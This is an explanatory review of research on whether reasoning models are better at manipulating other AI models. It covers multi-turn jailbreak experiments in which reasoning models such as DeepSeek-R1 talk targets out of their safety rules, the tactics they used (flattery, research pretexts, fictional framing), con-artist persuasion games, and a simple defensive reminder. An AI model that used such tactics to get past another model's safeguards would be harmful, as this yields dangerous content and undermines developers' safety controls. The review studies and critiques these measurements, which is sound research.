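# Does reasoning make an AI model better at manipulating other AI models?

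## What does it mean for one model to manipulate another?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Developers build systems in which several models exchange messages, so one model's output can change what another does. Since about 2023, researchers have tested whether one model can get another to break its safety rules, abandon a correct answer, or hand over money it should keep. Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, and it is an open question whether this makes them better at influencing other models.

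The usual definition of manipulation comes from work on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with human participants, defines it as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion, by contrast, supplies evidence and leaves the person free to weigh it. This definition of manipulation is hard to apply when the target is a model. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models lack mental states in the human sense, so it defines success by behaviour. An attempt succeeds if the target switches to the attacker's preferred answer after reading the attacker's message, and the persuasion rate is the share of cases in which this happens. On factual questions, the paper counts only cases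 where the target's first answer was correct, so every success is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one.

Other experiments between models also mostly score the outcome, with less attention to the attacker's method. Researchers in this field therefore use "manipulate" loosely, to cover lies, flattery, and sometimes an ordinary argument for a wrong answer.

### How a model learns to help, to refuse and to reason

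Developers first train a model to predict text, using a very large body of it. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on example requests paired with good answers, adjusting it until answers like those become more probable. They teach it to refuse requests partly by the same method, mixing in harmful requests paired with polite refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making these pairs about 5% of the examples is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

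In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A plainly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however useful it is, but a refusal that offers a safe alternative can still get a substantial one.

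OpenAI's earlier models learned to choose more sharply between complying and refusing, based on what the request seemed to be for. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with o3, a 2025 model, which answered a technical question in full when the wording was neutral but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded malicious. If a model's refusals depend on how a request reads, another party can sometimes avoid a refusal by changing the wording. Getting a model to produce content that its safety training should prevent is called a jailbreak.

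Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe one of the few fully published cases of reasoning training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They gave a base model problems in mathematics, coding and science with checkable answers, and rewarded it for a correct final answer in the right format, regardless of the content of its working. During training, the model wrote increasingly long working and went back over its own steps, and its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This written working is called the chain of thought, and a model that has learned to produce it is a reasoning model. This stage of training did not reward persuasion, so if reasoning models turn out to be better persuaders, the ability must have carried over from problem-solving or come from some other part of their training.

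### The basic experiment

Most experiments on this question have three roles. The attacker is a model that tries to change what another model, the target, says, believes or does. A judge, which may be a third model or a simple rule, scores whether the attacker succeeded.

In an invented example, a researcher gives the target 20 coins and tells it to look after them. The researcher tells the attacker, in an instruction the target never sees, to collect as many coins as possible for the roof of a village library. Each model sends six messages, and then a script counts the coins that changed hands. An attacker that is a reasoning model may write pages of notes between messages, but the target normally sees only the messages. After 100 conversations, attacker A has collected an average of 3 coins per conversation and attacker B has collected an average of 8.

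MakeMePay, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a real game of this type. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) tested fifteen models on an adapted version. The attacker plays a con artist, the target holds $100, and the two talk for up to ten turns. The score is the average donation over 250 conversations.

Small choices in a test's set-up can greatly change what its score means. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests. In three of them, the model under test had originally also played the target, so a model that was easy to fool would have looked like a good persuader. The researchers instead gave every model the same target. Some studies fix the attacker. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026) uses the small non-reasoning model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 as the attacker in 15-turn conversations with different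 reasoning models. That design measures how well reasoning models hold up under pressure, but it can't show whether reasoning helps an attacker.

Researchers also choose how many turns the attacker gets, and more turns don't obviously help it. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), attackers had five turns to get the target model to write an essay arguing against a scientific consensus. They had succeeded in 6% of conversations after the first turn, 22% after the second and 26% after the third, and the last two turns together added only about two percentage points. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) found that attackers' attempts to persuade became less frequent in ten-turn conversations, as the discussion drifted into side topics or mutual agreement. They used three rounds as their standard.

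Studies also differ in what they count as one attempt. Jailbreak studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test items that the judge counts as jailbreaks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) count an item as a success if any one of up to 25 outputs from the target is judged a jailbreak. Their percentages will be higher than those of a study that allows a single try, so comparing the two would be a mistake.

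Attacking models have quickly taken over more of the planning from people. In 2023 and 2024, people wrote most of the plan, and the attacking model filled it in from a prompt containing human-picked examples. In PAIR (2023), the model repeatedly rewrote one prompt, and the target saw each version with no memory of the earlier ones. GOAT (2024) held a real conversation but worked from a predefined list of attack strategies. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) dropped most of this scaffolding and left reasoning models to plan and run whole conversations from one set of instructions. Those instructions still included suggested persuasive strategies and advice on handling refusals, and a bare order to jailbreak did not seem to work. By October 2026, the attacker in *SEMA-Auto* (2026) had learned through training to read the target's replies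 and decide when to stop.

### Four meanings of "reasoning capability"

Someone might explain the coin game by saying that B reasons better than A. This could mean at least four things, and evidence for one does not settle whether the others are true.

B might just be the stronger model overall. Researchers usually measure this general capability with a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving such as MMLU-Pro, and Panfilov and colleagues compare attackers in this way. But every attacker in their study was an ordinary language model from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral or Qwen2.5 families, released in 2023 and 2024. Reasoning models such as o3 appeared only as targets, so the study has no direct evidence on attackers with reasoning training.

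Or B might be A after reasoning training. A clean test would train one base model in two ways that differ only in the reasoning training, but released models rarely allow this. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1 was also trained on writing and general questions, and went through a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. Guo and colleagues report scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that estimates how much people would like a model's answers to open-ended requests. A round of training aimed at reasoning raised the score from 50.1 to 55.8, while the final round raised it from 62.1 to 87.6. If R1 beats V3 in conversation, the later stages could easily account for some of the difference.

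In a third kind of comparison, B is the same model as A but with its thinking mode on. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B (both 2025), have a setting that turns the chain of thought on or off. This is the cleanest comparison available because nothing else about the model changes. However, a model with thinking turned off has still had its reasoning training and may have kept much of the benefit, so the training could have had an effect even if the setting makes no difference.

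Finally, B might be A with its chain of thought pasted into the message, so that the target reads it along with the argument. Zhao and colleagues test this separately from thinking mode. Hidden thinking had mixed effects on the persuasion rate, while showing the chain of thought to the target clearly raised it. A target that sees the chain of thought also reads a much longer message, so the gain may have little to do with the quality of the reasoning.

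Many comparisons blend several of these. Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked fifteen models, eight of which could reason. They ran five of those eight with thinking on and three with it off, and the fifteen models also differed enormously in size and age. That was reasonable for their purpose of finding out whether different tests agree, but nobody can determine the effect of reasoning from their rankings.

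### What reasoning might improve

Reasoning could plausibly help an attacker with three skills. The first is planning over several turns, such as deciding at the start of the coin game what to raise now and what to leave until the fourth message. The second is adapting to the target, which takes some theory of mind, the ability to work out what another party knows, believes and wants. A target that worries about waste needs a different argument from one that has never heard of the library. The third is choosing a strategy and dropping it if it fails. A private chain of thought lets a model do all this out of the target's sight.

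Mathematics problems give a model plenty of practice in planning and in checking its own steps, but no practice in reading another party, because they don't involve one. Planning therefore seems the most likely of the three to carry over from reasoning training. This is a guess based on the training material, and the experiments have to test it.

Tests of manipulation vary widely in how much they let the attacker plan and adapt. Among the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, one requires only a single rewritten text, so the attacker has nobody to adapt to and no later turns to plan for. In another, the attacker argues for a false claim using a strategy that the researchers assign. A third offers the attacker fifteen strategies and up to ten turns, and lets it decide how to use them. In MakeMeSay, an OpenAI game, the attacker has 15 rounds to get the target to say a codeword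 without noticing, which looks much more like a test of planning.

Unsurprisingly, the tests produce different rankings of how persuasive the models are. Seven different models came first in at least one of the nine tests. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, so a model that does well on one test may do badly on another.

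### Willingness and skill

Part of that disagreement comes from differences in willingness, which is whether a model attempts the manipulation at all. Safety training leads some models to decline. Skill is how often a model succeeds when it does try, and more of either willingness or skill can raise a score. If attacker A refused to ask for coins in 60 of its 100 conversations, its average of 3 coins per conversation rises to 7.5 across the 40 in which it tried, just below B's 8.

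A low score on a manipulation test is weak evidence that a model can't manipulate, because the model may have refused to try. Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model from Anthropic, was among the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, but among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. It refused every game of MakeMeSay. Refusals can also be hard to spot. GPT-5.6 Sol, another 2026 model, almost never declined outright to argue for a false claim, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of defending it. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% for all the models.

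Some studies measure whether a model tries to manipulate, while others measure whether it succeeds. Kowal and colleagues measured only attempts. They found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, tried to persuade on 59 of 100 plainly harmful topics, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. Panfilov and colleagues measured success, and removed the safety training from their attacker models before the tests so that refusals would not lower the scores. Neither measure can replace the other. In experiments that Akbulut and colleagues ran with 10,101 people, how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed anyone's mind.

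In reasoning models, skill at manipulation is especially hard to separate from willingness to attempt it, because training can change both at once. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI teaches its reasoning models to go through the relevant safety policy in their chain of thought before they answer. More reasoning could therefore make an attacker both more skilful and more likely to refuse. If a developer puts less work into refusals, its reasoning model might look like a far better manipulator than its rivals mainly because it agrees to the task.

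## How well do reasoning models talk other models out of their safety rules?

Reasoning models can talk many other models out of their safety rules, but how often they succeed depends heavily on the attacking model and the target. Most of the direct evidence comes from a study by Hagendorff and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. They had four reasoning models try to jailbreak nine target models and reported an overall success rate of 97.14%. That figure counts a request as a success if any one of the 36 pairs of models managed it, so it doesn't measure how often a typical pair succeeds. The claim that reasoning was responsible rests on one extra experiment with a single non-reasoning attacker.

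### Four attackers, nine targets and 70 requests

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, all released in 2025. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The targets were released in 2024 and 2025 and included ordinary models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and reasoning models, such as o4-mini.

The researchers used another model, Grok 3, to write 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven categories such as cybercrime, poison and self-harm, and then checked them by hand. They put each request in the attacker's system prompt, the instructions a model gets before a conversation starts. The target's system prompt told it only to be a helpful assistant. The conversation opened with a greeting, and the attacker had ten turns. The target could see the whole conversation each time it answered, so the attacker could build on what the target had already said.

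Every attacker tried every request on every target, producing 2,520 conversations and 25,200 answers. Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored each answer for harm from 0 to 5, where a 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers then averaged the three scores. An average of 5 requires a 5 from all three judges, so it appears to be a demanding standard.

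The judges were consistent about which answers were worse, with a mean intraclass correlation of 0.883, where 1 is perfect reliability. They agreed less on the exact score. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.516. Two of the judges were also targets and so graded some of their own answers, but the three researchers scored 100 answers themselves, and their averages closely matched the judges'. Nobody could check whether all the harmful instructions would work, so an answer with a top score looked like usable guidance but may have been partly wrong.

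The choice of scale also affects the results. In an appendix to the 2025 preprint of the study, Hagendorff and colleagues rescored a set of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash's conversations on a similar but more lenient scale from another paper. The share with the top score rose from 3.1% to 5.7%. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five automated multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests and found that changing the judge, or giving every attack the same number of turns and retries, substantially changed which attack looked strongest. Hagendorff and colleagues sensibly decline to compare their success rates with those of other studies.

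### Three attackers succeeded and one mostly failed

DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer to 63 of the 70 requests (90%) from at least one target. Grok 3 Mini did so for 61 (87.14%), Gemini 2.5 Flash for 50 (71.43%) and Qwen3 235B for 9 (12.86%). With 70 requests, the order of the first two means little, because the preprint's 95% confidence intervals for R1 (about 81% to 95%) and Grok 3 Mini (77% to 93%) overlap. Qwen3's interval, 7% to 23%, is far below both.

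Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model too, so its failure needs explaining. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, it often outlined its questions or explained its strategy to the target, despite instructions to keep its tactics to itself, and the target then recognised the attempt and refused. It also confused its role, and sometimes tried to prevent a jailbreak instead of carrying one out. Targets refused 2,003 times in its 6,300 exchanges, compared with 801 times in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Revealing its plan looks like a lack of skill, since a competent manipulator would hide it. The role confusion could come from poor instruction-following or from Qwen3's safety training.

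The other three attackers differed in what they did once a target had given in. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop asking. R1 often summarised what it had been told, and sometimes it recognised that a jailbreak had taken place, cited ethical concerns and withdrew. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. This is why Grok 3 Mini had the highest average harm score over all turns, 2.192 against R1's 1.845, even though R1 succeeded on slightly more requests. The average reflects how persistently an attacker continues after the target gives in, as well as how persuasive it is.

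Extra turns did not seem to help. All the attackers except Grok 3 Mini reached their highest score before the tenth turn, and success rates did not improve when the researchers allowed longer conversations. The article's list of limitations nevertheless suggests that more than ten turns might have produced more jailbreaks.

Results varied even more between targets than between attackers. Across its conversations with all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to just 2 of the 70 requests (2.86%). Llama 3.1 70B gave one to 23 requests, o4-mini to 24, GPT-4o to 43, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B to 50 each, and DeepSeek-V3 to 63 (90%), the most of any target. Claude 4 Sonnet refused in about half of its answers and DeepSeek-V3 in about 4%. Some of the weaker targets complied but added a disclaimer, such as calling the content educational or fictional. Grok 3 added one in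 60% of its answers.

To check whether the conversations made a difference, the researchers also sent the 70 requests directly to each target. The average harm score was below 0.5, and DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to only 3 requests. The increase from 3 requests to 63 overstates the effect of the conversations, because the target had one chance to give such an answer when asked directly and 40 chances in the conversations (four attackers with ten turns each). The average score per answer is a fairer comparison. It rose from under 0.5 to between 1.7 and 2.2 with the three successful attackers, even though the conversation averages include the harmless small talk at the start. So these attackers clearly got answers that the targets would not have given to a direct request.

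Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average score on the direct requests, at 0.457, but it was by far the hardest target to persuade over a conversation. Resisting direct requests and resisting gradual persuasion seem to be partly separate abilities.

### What the 97.14% counts

The headline figure, 97.14%, is the share of requests (68 of 70) for which at least one attacker got at least one target to give a top-scoring answer. Each request had 36 chances to succeed, one for each combination of attacker and target.

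With that many chances, even weak attackers would score very well. Suppose each pair had only a 10% chance of success on any request, independently of the other pairs. The chance that all 36 fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself 36 times, or about 2%:

1 − 0.9³⁶ ≈ 0.98

If pairs were independent, a 10% success rate per pair would produce a pooled rate of about 98%, slightly above the published figure. In practice, when one target refuses a request, the others are more likely to refuse it too, which lowers the pooled rate. Success rates also vary widely between pairs. The calculation shows only that readers can infer almost nothing from a pooled rate of 97% about how often a typical attack works.

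The published numbers imply that at least 10% of the 2,520 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Adding up the requests on which each of the seven targets listed above gave a top-scoring answer gives 255, and each of those needed at least one successful conversation. The true share is probably a good deal higher, since several attackers will often have jailbroken the same target on the same request. For Gemini 2.5 Flash as an attacker, the success rate was at most 31%, compared with its pooled score of 71.43%, if 3.1% of the answers in its 630 conversations got the top score. That would be about 195 of 6,300 answers, and each successful conversation needed at least one of them. The preprint does not state outright that the 3.1% covers Gemini's conversations as attacker, but the reported test statistic fits 6,300 answers and does not fit the 2,800 it gave as a target.

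Research on jailbreaks has the same problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons are between attack success rates that measure different things. They liken this to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Comparing a rate that counts the best of many tries with a rate that counts a single try is a similar mistake. Counting the best of many is common and can be reasonable. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, counts a test item as a success if at least one attack works, and plots the result against the number of calls to the target, so readers can see how much the extra tries raised the success rate.

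In a test on newer models, three attackers together found more successful inputs than the best one alone, but fewer per attempt. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a July 2026 benchmark of attacks on AI agents, ran three attackers against each of three defenders: an Opus model from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model. The best single attacker found 15 successful inputs against Opus, 16 against GPT-5.4 and 24 against Gemini. All three attackers together found 25, 30 and 53, which is 1.7 to 2.2 times as many, using three times as many attempts.

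A developer who wants to know whether any publicly available model could extract dangerous instructions from its product should care about the best result across all 36 pairs, because a determined person can try them all. But this pooled rate is close to useless for judging whether reasoning makes a model a better manipulator. It would stay at 90% or more even if only R1 had done well and the other three attackers had failed completely.

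### Does the control show that reasoning is essential?

The 2025 preprint had no non-reasoning attacker, so it could not show that reasoning mattered. For the journal version, Hagendorff and colleagues added one, DeepSeek-V3, gave it the same instructions as the reasoning models, and ran it on a random subset of the requests. Its average harm score was 0.885, less than half of R1's 1.845, and only 4 of the 900 answers it drew from targets got the top score. They conclude that advanced reasoning is "indeed essential for achieving high jailbreak success rates".

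The 4 in 900 is a share of individual answers, but R1's 90% is a share of requests, each of which gave R1 90 chances (nine targets with ten turns each). Comparing the two directly and concluding that R1 was about 200 times as good would repeat the mistake that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. The table below compares the attackers on the same measures as far as the published figures allow. The ranges come from counting. For example, R1 needed at least 63 top-scoring answers to succeed on 63 requests, which is 1% of the 6,300 answers. The 900 answers in the V3 test correspond to ten requests, and its four top scores could have come from one to four of them.

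| Attacker | Average harm score | Answers with top score | Conversations with top score | Requests with top score from any target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 2.192 | at least 1.0% | at least 9.7% | 87.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.845 | at least 1.0% | at least 10% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.704 | 3.1% | 7.9% to 31% | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning) | 0.885 | 0.4% | 1.1% to 4.4% | 10% to 40% |
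| Qwen3 235B | 0.55 | at least 0.1% | at least 1.4% | 12.86% |

V3 still scores well below the three successful reasoning models on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about seven times as many top scores per answer as V3. The difference is too large to be luck alone, although ten requests is a small sample. The article also compares V3's average on those ten requests with R1's average on all 70. If the ten were harder than average, the real gap would be smaller.

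A difference in willingness doesn't explain V3's weak result well. The researchers chose V3 because its relatively weak safety training made it unlikely to decline the attacker's role. R1 sometimes withdrew partway through, which lowered its average, but it still scored higher than V3. This makes V3 a more informative comparison than a heavily safety-trained model would have been.

V3, a non-reasoning model, beat Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, by 0.885 to 0.55, so reasoning training is not enough to make a good attacker. Hagendorff and colleagues claim that it is necessary, but one non-reasoning model that did badly can't establish that. Someone would have to test several strong non-reasoning models and find that they all fail. Their review of earlier work also gives a reason to doubt the claim, because it includes X-Teaming, a 2025 attack system that used a non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5 32B,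 to plan its multi-turn jailbreaks. That model had much more help from surrounding software than V3 did, so the V3 result can at most support the narrower claim that reasoning is needed when the attacker has only a page of instructions.

Even the narrower claim is shaky, because the researchers refined that page of instructions through extensive pretesting for the reasoning models and then gave V3 the same text. V3 might have done better with instructions tuned on it. V3 also lacks a hidden chain of thought, so any planning it does in words has to appear in its message to the target. Qwen3 shows how much a visible plan can hurt a model's chances. V3 may therefore have lost partly because it had no private place to plan, which a researcher could give any model with a few lines of code. That would still be a benefit of reasoning in some sense, but a different one from the skill a model acquires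 in reasoning training.

The control, V3, had the same instructions and ten turns but mostly failed, so those alone can't explain R1's success. Something that R1 has and V3 lacks must have helped. The two share a base model, so the candidates are R1's reasoning training, the rest of its later training, and its hidden chain of thought at run time. Published results for R1 and V3 alone can't separate these. Two of the attackers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, have a thinking mode, so rerunning them with it switched off would have been an obvious and easy addition.

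### The attackers mostly used the tactics they were given

If reasoning makes a model a better manipulator by letting it plan, its choice of tactics might show signs of planning. Hagendorff and colleagues had two research assistants read a sample of conversations and sort the attackers' tactics into nine categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested a tenth and then labelled every message. Flattery or rapport-building appeared in 84.75% of the attackers' messages, an educational or research pretext in 68.56%, a hypothetical or fictional setting in 65.67%, and heavy technical jargon in 44.42%. Many messages combined several of these.

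The tactics largely matched the ones suggested in the attackers' instructions, and the researchers saw "little additional creativity". This partly conflicts with their description of the models as autonomous agents that plan their own attacks. People had supplied most of the tactics, and the models carried them out fluently and adapted them to the conversation.

An attacking model's success may depend more on how well it writes persuasive messages than on how well it devises strategies. Zhang and colleagues swapped the parts of existing multi-turn attacks one at a time and found that the part that writes the next message accounted for most of the variation in success. The parts that revise a failed message, or decide whether to continue or start again, brought moderate gains. Having a model invent a range of new strategies was often unnecessary, since repeated random attempts at one fixed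 strategy could do about as well.

However, the labelling model was given each message separately, so the frequencies don't capture plans that stretched over several turns, such as asking an early question to make a later one seem natural. This is a serious gap because one would expect reasoning to help with such plans. The percentages also measure how often attackers used a tactic, not how well it worked. Flattery may appear in most messages because models flatter readily.

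*Adaptive Adversaries* provides better evidence that attackers benefit from adapting. The researchers gave an Opus attacker up to 15 attempts in each of 36 contests. It won 13 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, and none when it could not. The defender normally had no memory of earlier attempts, so the attacker gained by learning what failed, not by building trust. The test covers only three scenarios, and the same model played the attacker in both conditions, so it does not show whether a non-reasoning model could have used the history equally well. The result does suggest that a large part of the skill is reading the target's replies, rather than working through a prepared list of tactics.

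### A simple defence worked in a small test

Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a defence. They attached a fixed note to every message the target received, with an instruction to refuse firmly if any message so far had asked for harmful content or worked towards it. They ran R1 against all nine targets on ten randomly chosen requests. Only 5 of the 900 answers got the top score. With the note, R1's average harm score fell from 1.844 to 0.855, and the highest score in each conversation fell from an average of 4.019 to 2.552.

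With the note in place, R1 did about as well as V3 had done without it (0.855 and 5 top scores, against 0.885 and 4). One short reminder thus reduced R1's success by roughly the gap between the two models without it, which means that R1's advantage depended on targets that had not been warned. This suggests that many of the targets could already recognise a harmful conversation but had not treated the earlier messages as relevant.

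The test was small, and nobody has shown that the defence would last. R1 had no chance to learn about the note and work around it, and the researchers did not test the note against the other attackers. The average best score was still 2.552 out of 5, so some harmful material got through. The researchers did not measure how often the note would make a target refuse innocent requests, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses, and they acknowledge that this needs study. They mention filtering the target's answers instead, but consider this too slow and expensive if several judge models must check every reply.

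### The "alignment regression" claim

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude from these results that there is an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models can break down the safeguards of earlier, less capable ones. If they are right, safety training that was adequate at a model's release could later become inadequate, even if the model stays the same. They want developers to train models to refuse to attack other models, as well as to resist attacks.

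The mechanism is plausible, and the recommendation is a good one whether or not the trend exists. But a regression is a change over time, and the experiment took place at one time. It included no earlier attackers apart from V3, and it didn't measure general capability, so attack success can't be plotted against it. Newer attackers weren't more successful among the four tested. Qwen3 235B came out a few months after R1 and did far worse. The targets' resistance didn't follow their release dates either. Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the newest, was the most resistant, but Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, resisted better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. Differences in how developers trained their models seem to have mattered more than release dates.

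The claim requires attackers to improve faster than targets, and only tests that follow both over several generations could show that. No one seems to have published a direct replication with the models of late 2026. *Adaptive Adversaries* includes newer models, and its attackers still found ways past GPT-5.4 and the others. The number of successes was still rising when the attackers reached the 15-attempt limit. But the benchmark uses different tasks and counts successes differently, so its results can't show whether the balance between attackers and targets has shifted since 2025.

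## Does turning on a model's thinking make its arguments more persuasive?

In the most direct test so far, turning on a model's thinking did not reliably make its arguments more persuasive. Zhao and colleagues tested three models from 2025 with thinking on and off, and each wrote a single message arguing for a wrong answer. When the thinking stayed hidden, two of the models became less persuasive and the third improved slightly. Persuasion rose sharply only when the target model could read the thinking text along with the argument. In the one pair of models tested with meaningless filler of the same length, the filler produced most of that gain.

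### Why switching thinking on and off is a good test

Turning thinking on and off in one model keeps its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, the same. This avoids the problem with comparing DeepSeek-R1 and V3, which differ in their training. The model's willingness to argue for a false claim can still differ, because thinking gives it a chance to identify the claim as false.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the thinking switch works in Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 family of models. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning in a marked-off block before answering. With thinking off, the software supplies an empty block in advance, and the model goes straight to the answer.

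The test has two weaknesses. Alibaba trained its flagship Qwen3 models on a mixture of examples with and without thinking, so they may have learned slightly different styles of answer for the two modes. A model can also continue to reason in its visible answer after thinking is turned off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines this behavior and tries increasingly strict ways of suppressing it, up to supplying the opening words of the answer so that the model only has to finish the sentence. A persuasion experiment can't go that far, because the visible answer has to be an argument. If the attacker reasons in its visible answer when thinking is off, the measured difference between on and off will understate the benefit of reasoning.

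### How the experiment worked

Zhao and colleagues had pairs of models try to persuade each other, using seven models released in 2024 and 2025. They tested three of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B (a small model from the Chinese company Tencent), both with thinking on and with it off, which made ten configurations in total. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 always had thinking on, and Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have no thinking mode.

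The factual questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on academic subjects. The researchers arranged the options so the right answer was always A, and kept only the questions the target had already answered correctly. They told the attacker to treat option D as true and argue for it. The target then saw the question again with the attacker's message, and had to reply with a single letter. The attacker succeeded only if that letter was D.

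For the opinion half of the experiment, the researchers used 1,000 claims that a target could support, oppose or be neutral about. The attacker succeeded if it moved the target one step, for example from support to neutral. They left o4-mini out of this half because it refused to answer many of the questions.

Always putting the wrong answer at D could distort the results, because some models favour particular letters. When the researchers swapped the positions, the absolute rates changed but the pattern across models stayed the same. The differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

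Success depended more on the target than on the attacker. Weaker models, as measured by a mathematics benchmark, were clearly easier to persuade, but stronger models were not obviously better at persuading. Models were also persuaded more often on opinions than on facts.

### Hidden thinking made no consistent difference

When the target couldn't see the model's thinking, turning thinking on lowered the average persuasion rate on factual questions by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 for Hunyuan. If private thinking gave an attacker a large advantage, at least one of these models should have become much more persuasive.

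Zhao and colleagues suggest that the attacker's thinking may leave conflicting material in its message. This is plausible because a model that works through an exam question before arguing for D has a good chance of finding that the answer is A, and its argument may then show some of that doubt. Gemini had the largest drop and is probably the best of the three at exam questions, which fits this explanation, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol often corrected false claims it was supposed to defend, which may be a more extreme case of the same effect.

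If that explanation is right, hidden thinking reduced the attackers' commitment to the task more than their skill. The result would then be a poor guide to attackers that don't have to defend a plain falsehood, such as those trying to get money or a secret.

This problem should affect opinion claims less, because they have no right answer for the attacker to discover. In a small follow-up, the researchers had targets rate their support for a claim from 1 to 5, and measured how far each target moved as a fraction of the distance it could have moved. Hunyuan moved Qwen2.5-7B by 0.93 of that distance whether thinking was on or off. When Hunyuan argued with another copy of itself, the attacker's thinking changed the result by no more than 0.01. These scores are so close to the maximum of 1 that better arguments could hardly have raised them, which makes the follow-up only weak evidence that thinking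 doesn't help.

### The 21-point gain came from showing the thinking to the target

On factual questions, showing the target the attacker's thinking text before its argument raised the persuasion rate by an average of 21.07 points compared with showing the argument alone. The attacker's thinking was on in both conditions, so this rise doesn't measure the effect of turning thinking on.

Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning enhances an agent's persuasive power, and in their introduction they attribute this to "enabling reasoning". Both claims depend on the other model seeing the attacker's reasoning. In their results, an attacker that keeps its reasoning private has no consistent advantage.

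This matters because many deployed systems don't reveal the raw chain of thought, and some release only a summary. A target would normally see an attacker's thinking only if someone had built the system to pass it on. That could happen where several models work on a task together and share their full output, but the risk is narrower than a reader might assume from the abstract.

### Filler worked almost as well as reasoning

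To find out why the shown text was so effective, the researchers replaced it with other material and kept the argument unchanged. The attacker was Hunyuan with thinking on, and the target was Qwen2.5-7B. Hunyuan's thinking averaged 362 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), or very roughly 270 words.

| Text shown with the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
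| Hunyuan's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Padding tokens, same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens, same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Hunyuan's own thinking added 19.5 points. Meaningless padding added 16, and random tokens did nearly as well. Repeating the conclusion was more effective than Hunyuan's own thinking.

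In a later version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues controlled for length more tightly. As the padding grew from 20 to 1,000 tokens, the persuasion rate rose from 47.0% to 67.8%. With random tokens it rose from 54.7% to 66.2%, and with the repeated conclusion from 62.3% to 77.1%. Length therefore has an effect of its own, but it can't be the whole explanation, because 20 tokens of the conclusion raised persuasion as much as several hundred tokens of padding.

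The researchers then fixed the total at 362 tokens and varied how often the conclusion appeared, filling the rest with padding. Stating the conclusion once raised the persuasion rate to about 73%, from 62.3% with padding alone. Stating it ten times did no better, and placing it at the start, middle or end made little difference. All the benefit in this test came from the first restatement, although Zhao and colleagues describe repetition as one of the causes of persuasion.

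For this pair of models, these controls give no evidence that a coherent chain of thought was more persuasive than a bare restatement of the answer in a message of the same length. Hunyuan's thinking beat padding by 3.5 points, but it probably also mentioned the answer Hunyuan was arguing for, and padding with one sentence restating that answer did better than the thinking.

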